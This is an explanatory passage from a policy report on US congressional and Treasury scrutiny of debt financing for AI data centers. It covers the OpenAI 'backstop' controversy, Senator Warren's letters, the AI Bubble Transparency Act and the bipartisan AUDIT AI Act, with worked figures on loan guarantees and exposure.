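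A Treasury spokesperson told NOTUS that the findings were unvetted and did not represent the department's policies or views. The spokesperson said the official position was that AI would be "a key driver of America’s new Golden Age". The draft had no formal approval, so "unvetted" was a fair description, but it does not show that the analysts were wrong.

The Treasury doesn't appear to have published the draft in the five months since. NOTUS did not report whether the senators' letter had prompted it, whether the analysts had used confidential data, or how much they thought lenders might lose. The draft is evidence that officials took the danger seriously, but it can't replace the investigation the senators requested.

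### The administration's case

Bessent made the case for the AI boom in a speech in New York on June 25. He compared it favorably with the dotcom era, when new technology made workers more productive, and said similar gains should be the goal for AI. According to NOTUS, he asked, "Could we do at least that?" and "Can we do maybe more?"

If AI makes the economy grow faster, debts of all kinds become easier to repay. Suppose a $30 trillion economy would normally grow by 2% a year, and AI raises that to 2.5%. After five years, annual output would be about $820 billion higher than without AI, which is more than the $750 billion that Bessent said the largest technology companies were investing in 2026. Businesses and workers would have more income, and tax revenue would rise. On this view, regulators who discourage lenders from financing data centers could do more harm than the loans would have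 done.

But the companies that borrowed might not receive the gains. If competition pushes down the price of AI, much of the $820 billion would go to the businesses that use AI and their customers, and data center owners could still default. In the dotcom era, many telecommunications companies that had borrowed to build networks went bankrupt, though people continued to use the networks and productivity kept rising.

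The growth so far is also weak evidence that the debt will pay off. Skinner told the council in March that AI-driven investment had contributed 0.3 percentage points to US economic growth in 2025. A data center counts toward growth in the year it is built, even if nobody later rents it. Productivity gains would have to come from customers who use it.

Bessent's other argument was about China. At a meeting of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, other leaders had named safety and job losses as the main risks from AI. Bessent said he seemed to stun them by replying that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". If the United States can lose its lead permanently, a slower buildout risks harm that does not show up in bank accounts or bond prices, and the government might reasonably accept some financial risk to avoid that harm.

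This is a stronger argument against limiting loans to data centers than against collecting data on those loans. An OFR request would take lenders some time and money, and news of an investigation might make some of them more cautious, but it would not stop anyone from building. If confidence suddenly fell, the neoclouds and AI developers that depend on outside money could no longer raise it and would have to stop building, and the United States would then fall behind in the way Bessent fears.

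## What did the senators do next?

Warren led most of the follow-up. She tried to get a promise that taxpayers would not have to rescue AI companies, and she wrote a bill to require the data collection that the Treasury had not agreed to.

### OpenAI's "backstop"

The argument about a rescue began on November 5, 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee, that allows the financing to happen". According to the television station KION, she said this would make borrowing cheaper and let a company borrow more on top of its own money. When the interviewer asked if she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly", as Warren (2026) later reminded the company.

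Friar was right about how a guarantee works. Suppose a company wants to buy $10 billion of chips, and lenders will provide $7 billion at 10%. With a federal guarantee, they might provide $9 billion at 6%. The company then needs only $1 billion of its own money instead of $3 billion, and its first-year interest falls from $700 million to $540 million. But if the company fails before repaying anything and the chips sell for $4 billion, the government owes the lenders $5 billion.

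She withdrew the remark that night. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers". Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) also quotes him as saying that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

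But OpenAI had asked the White House for other kinds of help. In March 2025 it recommended tax credits, loans and "other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, including itself. In an October 27 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. He also asked for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers of materials and grid equipment, such as copper and transformers.

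The tax credit would have helped OpenAI's projects directly. Warren put it at 35%, so a developer could have claimed $3.5 billion on $10 billion of qualifying spending. The loan guarantees would have helped OpenAI only indirectly, by speeding up the supply of parts. Warren blurred this difference in a November 18 letter to two White House officials, posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), when she wrote that OpenAI wanted guarantees or grants that could prop up its own "risky investments in commercial data centers". Lehane had not asked for that in October, though the loans OpenAI recommended in March could have gone to data centers.

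The Trump administration quickly rejected a bailout. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, wrote on November 6 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to The Blaze. He reasoned that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would replace it. Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration.

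### Help before a crash and rescue after one

Sacks and Altman ruled out a bailout, while Warren also worried about support that the government might give in advance. The forms of help differ in when the government pays:

| Form of help | When the government decides | When it pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax credit or grant | Before or during construction | Whether or not the project succeeds |
| Loan guarantee | Before the company borrows | Only if the borrower defaults |
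| Bailout | After the company or its lenders get into trouble | At once, often with little time to set terms |

A guarantee can therefore lead to the same payment as a bailout. The government can at least charge a fee for a guarantee, limit the amount and demand a share of the profits. But lenders with a guarantee have less reason to check whether the project makes sense.

Sacks's reasoning works if one developer fails because customers prefer a competitor, but less well if AI revenue disappoints everywhere, because the competitors would be in trouble too. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that no technology company is "too big to fail" in the way banks were, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. He is probably right about OpenAI itself, but the failure of a large insurer or several credit funds that have lent to data centers could cut off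 credit to other businesses. An official who had sincerely promised never to rescue an AI company might still rescue its lenders. In September 2008, the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, then rescued the insurer AIG a day later.

On October 29, 2026, Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, Rep. Maxine Waters of California and 11 other House Democrats introduced a resolution opposing in advance any emergency lending or capital injections to prop up insolvent AI companies. They wanted those companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy, and the government to spend its money on jobs, unemployment insurance and other help for the public (Congressional Progressive Caucus, *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout*, 2026).

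The resolution would not bind a future government, and its specific demands concern AI companies and their executives more than their lenders. It also calls for protecting people with pensions and retirement funds. If those funds had bought data center bonds, protecting these people might still mean covering some of the lenders' losses. Dean Baker, an economist who praised the resolution, seemed to expect some kind of bailout and wanted it designed to benefit the whole country.

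### Warren's questions for OpenAI

Warren wrote to Altman on January 28, 2026, six days after the letter to Bessent, and released her letter to Altman the next day. She gave him the same deadline, February 13. She accepted that tax credits and loan guarantees can be useful, but objected to arrangements in which the public takes the risk and shareholders keep the gains. She asked which forms of support OpenAI had requested, whom it had met in government, how much a guarantee would reduce its borrowing costs, and whether it would share any resulting profits with taxpayers. She also requested yearly revenue forecasts through 2032 and asked whether any ChatGPT subscription made money.

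Warren noted that Altman had declined guarantees only for OpenAI. If the government guaranteed loans for the whole industry, OpenAI could benefit without a guarantee of its own. Citing the Financial Times, Warren wrote that other companies had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for OpenAI. A federal guarantee on Oracle's or CoreWeave's debt would make it cheaper for them to build for OpenAI, and none of that debt would appear on OpenAI's balance sheet.

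Her estimate of OpenAI's shortfall is rough. She subtracted $1.1 trillion of revenue from $1.4 trillion of spending commitments, which leaves a gap of $300 billion. The revenue figure assumes $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years. It omits the $90 billion that OpenAI expected to take in during 2026 and 2027, which would shrink the gap to $210 billion. But she also assumed that OpenAI could spend all its revenue on these commitments. If it needed even a fifth of its revenue, including the $90 billion, for staff and other costs, the gap would be almost $450 billion.

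OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly. The White House had not replied to the November 18 letter either, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Warren had asked in that letter whether officials had prepared any plan for an "explicit or implicit backstop", so Sacks's public statement answered only part of her question.

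### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

Senators Warren and Blumenthal introduced the *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) on June 10 and announced it the next day. The bill would turn most of the January letter's requests into legal duties.

The Senate bill would give the director of the OFR 180 days after it became law to order all financial companies to report their exposure to AI. The reports would have to cover both debt and equity in chipmakers, data centers, hyperscalers, neoclouds, AI developers and data infrastructure companies. The director could exempt small companies, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets and any financial company with less than $500 million of exposure.

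For each debt, a lender would report:

- the type of debt, the amount, the interest rate and the term
- the company that issued it or is on the other side of the deal
- the collateral
- the borrower's line of business, revenue, profit, market value and total debt, including liabilities that it keeps off its balance sheet.

The list for equity is similar but shorter. It leaves out, perhaps by accident, the name of the company whose shares the investor holds. The director could ask for that name and anything else needed to judge the exposure, and would be required to use the OFR's existing subpoena power against companies that did not comply.

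Within a year of the bill becoming law, the FSOC's chair would have to publish a report on the findings. The report would have to assess how large and interconnected the exposures are, how a severe fall in the value of AI debt and shares could threaten the financial system, and how far companies are exposed through loans to other financial companies. The last of these worried Federal Reserve officials in October. The council would also have to recommend to its member agencies and Congress ways to reduce the risks.

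| | January letter | June bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposures covered | AI debt | AI debt and equity |
| Deadline for demanding data | None | 180 days after enactment |
| Public report | Not requested | Within one year |
| Data for Congress | Not requested | Unredacted, within one year |
| Recommendations | Requested | Required, with no separate deadline |
| Could the Treasury decline? | Yes | No, if the bill became law |

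The OFR could already demand most of this data, but the bill would require it to do so. The larger legal change is that some members of Congress would receive the full data. The OFR now needs the council's permission to give companies' data to outsiders, but the bill would require it to send the data to the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate Banking Committee and the House Financial Services Committee. Members of both parties could then check whether the public report gave a fair account.

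The schedule is tight. PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills, says the collection would be complete within 180 days, but the bill sets that deadline only for the order. If the OFR used all 180 days, about six months would remain for companies to answer and for officials to check the data and write the report. The OFR took 23 months from proposing its repo data collection to receiving any data. This collection would be quicker, because Congress would already have decided whether to collect the data and roughly what to ask for. But the bill provides no money or staff for the office, which is shrinking.

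### What supporters want it to reveal

The main argument for the bill is that too little is known about how AI investment is financed. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, quoted by the Senate Banking Committee, said that trillions of dollars of AI investment relied on complex financial engineering and that "we don't know enough about it". Maya Jenkins of Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argued that private funds can borrow too much and deal with their own affiliates while hiding the details from regulators.

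Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, said the crashes of 1929 and 2008 had shown the danger of financial institutions borrowing heavily to buy shares and debt, and that regulators needed to understand institutions' "leveraged exposure" to AI. A pension fund that buys $1 billion of AI bonds with its own money can hold them through a crash, but a hedge fund that borrowed $900 million to buy the same bonds loses all the money it put in if their price falls by 10%.

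The bill's list omits the information Allen considers most important. It includes how much a company holds, but not how much the company borrowed to buy those holdings or when the debt is due. It also omits guarantees from other companies, such as Broadcom's promise to cover the notes on Anthropic's chips, unless they count as collateral. The director could add these items under the general power to ask for more, but a director who disliked the collection could leave them out and still comply with the law.

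The bill also requires only one order and one report. Borrowers were issuing advanced computing debt so quickly in 2026 that a report that took a year would miss a large amount of it. The OFR could use its existing powers to issue another order and write another report, but the Treasury would again decide whether to do so.

### Confidentiality, cost and duplication

Lenders have good reason to worry about unredacted data. It would show which insurer or fund holds a weak neocloud's debt, and at what interest rate. If someone leaked the data during a sell-off, investors might rush to withdraw their money, the kind of run the senators want to prevent. But secrecy can also feed a panic, as Barr had warned. Congress could make a leak less likely by letting the four lawmakers read the data at the OFR instead of receiving copies.

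The cost would depend heavily on the exemptions. AIMA's *U.S. Senate Introduces AI Bubble Transparency Act*, a summary by a trade body for investment funds, notes that some smaller companies may not have to report. The $500 million threshold would exempt many of them, but if 100 insurers each held $400 million of data center debt, $40 billion could go unreported.

Reporting equity holdings would produce far more paperwork than reporting debt. A $10 billion US stock index fund with a quarter of its money in Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta would have to report $2.5 billion of exposure, even though it has not borrowed and much of those companies' value comes from businesses other than AI. The information could still help regulators find investors who bought AI shares with borrowed money, but they could get it with less paperwork by asking only investors that borrow.

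Some of the reporting would also be redundant. If 50 lenders hold Oracle's bonds, all 50 would have to report Oracle's revenue, profit and debt, which anyone can find in Oracle's accounts. Bank regulators also already have much of the data on banks' loans. For a private company, some lenders may not know the figures. These are mostly drafting problems, which the Senate could fix by having lenders identify each borrower and letting the OFR look up the rest, and by concentrating on insurers and private funds, where the least information is public.

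### Other letters and an October report

On May 13, Warren sent a related letter to Bessent and Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that deregulation had worsened the risks in private credit.

On June 8 she wrote to Sen. Tim Scott of South Carolina, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, asking him to call Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to a hearing on AI. The letter covered AI debt, electricity bills, cybersecurity and chip exports to China. She wanted Bessent to explain how the administration would prevent a crash and keep families from paying for a bailout. Scott had already scheduled an AI hearing for that week without the administration witnesses she wanted, and he did not have to hold another.

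She also questioned the large investment firms KKR, BlackRock, Brookfield Infrastructure Partners and Blackstone about their data centers. Traders Union's *Senate panel probes private equity data center investments* puts their investments at $45.7 billion in 2025 and gives a June 27 deadline for replies. It is unclear whether any replied. The letters concerned rising power costs as well as ownership, and the examples were mostly purchases of whole companies, such as Blackstone's $10 billion acquisition of the data center developer QTS. Blackstone would be an especially useful witness on debt because it also helped finance Anthropic's chips.

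On October 8, Warren and her co-authors released a Senate report accusing large technology companies of misleading the public about the costs and benefits of data centers, according to *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers* (Popli, 2026). The dispute is mainly about whether communities should welcome data centers, but it can also affect lenders. If local opposition delays a data center, the developer pays interest for longer before collecting any rent. On an $8 billion loan at 7%, a year's delay adds $560 million in interest.

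### A second bill, with Republican sponsors

Warren's bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and does not appear to have advanced since. In late June, PolicyRisk listed Blumenthal as its only cosponsor and recorded no votes. No Republican had cosponsored it, and neither had Van Hollen or Smith, who had signed the January letter.

Two Republicans did support a different approach after the autumn sell-off. On November 19, John Kennedy of Louisiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota joined Democrats Mark Warner of Virginia and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland in introducing the AUDIT AI Act. The bill would give the SEC 180 days to write rules requiring public companies outside finance to disclose how they pay for AI. All four senators sit on the Banking Committee, according to Faisal (2026), in *Four Senators Want Public Companies to Show Investors the Debt and Deals*.

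Those companies would have to identify their joint ventures, SPVs and other significant financing arrangements in quarterly and annual reports. IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026) adds that the arrangements could include leases and guarantees, and that the SEC might also require details of debt and major counterparties. The SEC would study whether current financial statements give a fair picture of AI spending, including how long companies assume their equipment will last. These measures would address the senators' January complaints about hidden debt and short-lived chips.

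The two bills would reveal different parts of the same deal. Under the AUDIT AI Act, Meta might have to tell investors more about its guarantee at Hyperion and about the SPV that borrowed the money, but it would not have to find out which insurers hold the bonds. Under Warren's bill, those insurers would report their holdings to the OFR, but the public would see only what the council chose to publish. The AUDIT AI Act also would not require a private credit fund to list its loans or a privately held neocloud to disclose its debts.

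Sponsoring the bill does not mean that its Republican sponsors endorse an investigation by the FSOC. Requiring companies to inform their shareholders is a more familiar idea than having a Treasury office collect confidential data from lenders. Kennedy had also joined Warner in August on the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which would give the FSOC duties concerning AI in the financial sector, a separate problem from the debt that pays for data centers.

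### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Warren is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee, according to PYMNTS's *Warren Poised to Lead Senate Banking as FinTechs Weigh Launch Risks* (2026). Political Wire's *Elizabeth Warren Gears Up to Take On Wall Street* (2026) quotes a Politico forecast that she will be the most "aggressive" chair in decades. Republicans control the committee until the new Congress meets in January 2027.

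Warren will then be able to schedule the hearing she could only ask Scott to hold. The majority can also issue subpoenas that require officials and business leaders to testify under oath, according to EconoTimes' *Warren’s Proposed Banking Agenda Targets Costs and Tech Oversight* (2026), which cites CNBC. The committee could ask Bessent what his AI working group has found, or ask the insurer Athene how much of Anthropic's chip debt it holds. It could question a few large lenders without the OFR's help, but its own staff could hardly collect and compare thousands of loans. Officials can also resist subpoenas, and the resulting court cases may take months or years.

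Passing the bill will be much harder than holding a hearing. Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends, so Warren and Blumenthal would have to introduce theirs again. Warren could then bring it to a committee vote, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the full Senate, which almost certainly means winning over some Republicans. President Trump could also veto it. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, the OFR would have until late August to order the data, and the public report would be due by March 1, 2028.

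The AUDIT AI Act would expire too, but its sponsors already include two Republicans. Warner told reporters that his first priority for the final weeks of the old Congress was a bipartisan AI safety bill, and that he hoped to advance the disclosure bill soon afterward. Warren could combine the two approaches, but adding a compulsory OFR data collection might lose her the Republican votes.

Other priorities may also leave the committee less time for AI debt. An anonymous aide told CNBC that Warren was considering limits on credit card interest, help with medical and student debt, more affordable housing, tighter controls on chip exports, rules for AI and stronger oversight of prediction markets. EconoTimes did not list data center debt among the priorities, and Warren had not announced a final agenda. But the aide said Warren wanted technology executives, Wall Street executives and administration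 officials to preserve their documents and prepare to answer questions.
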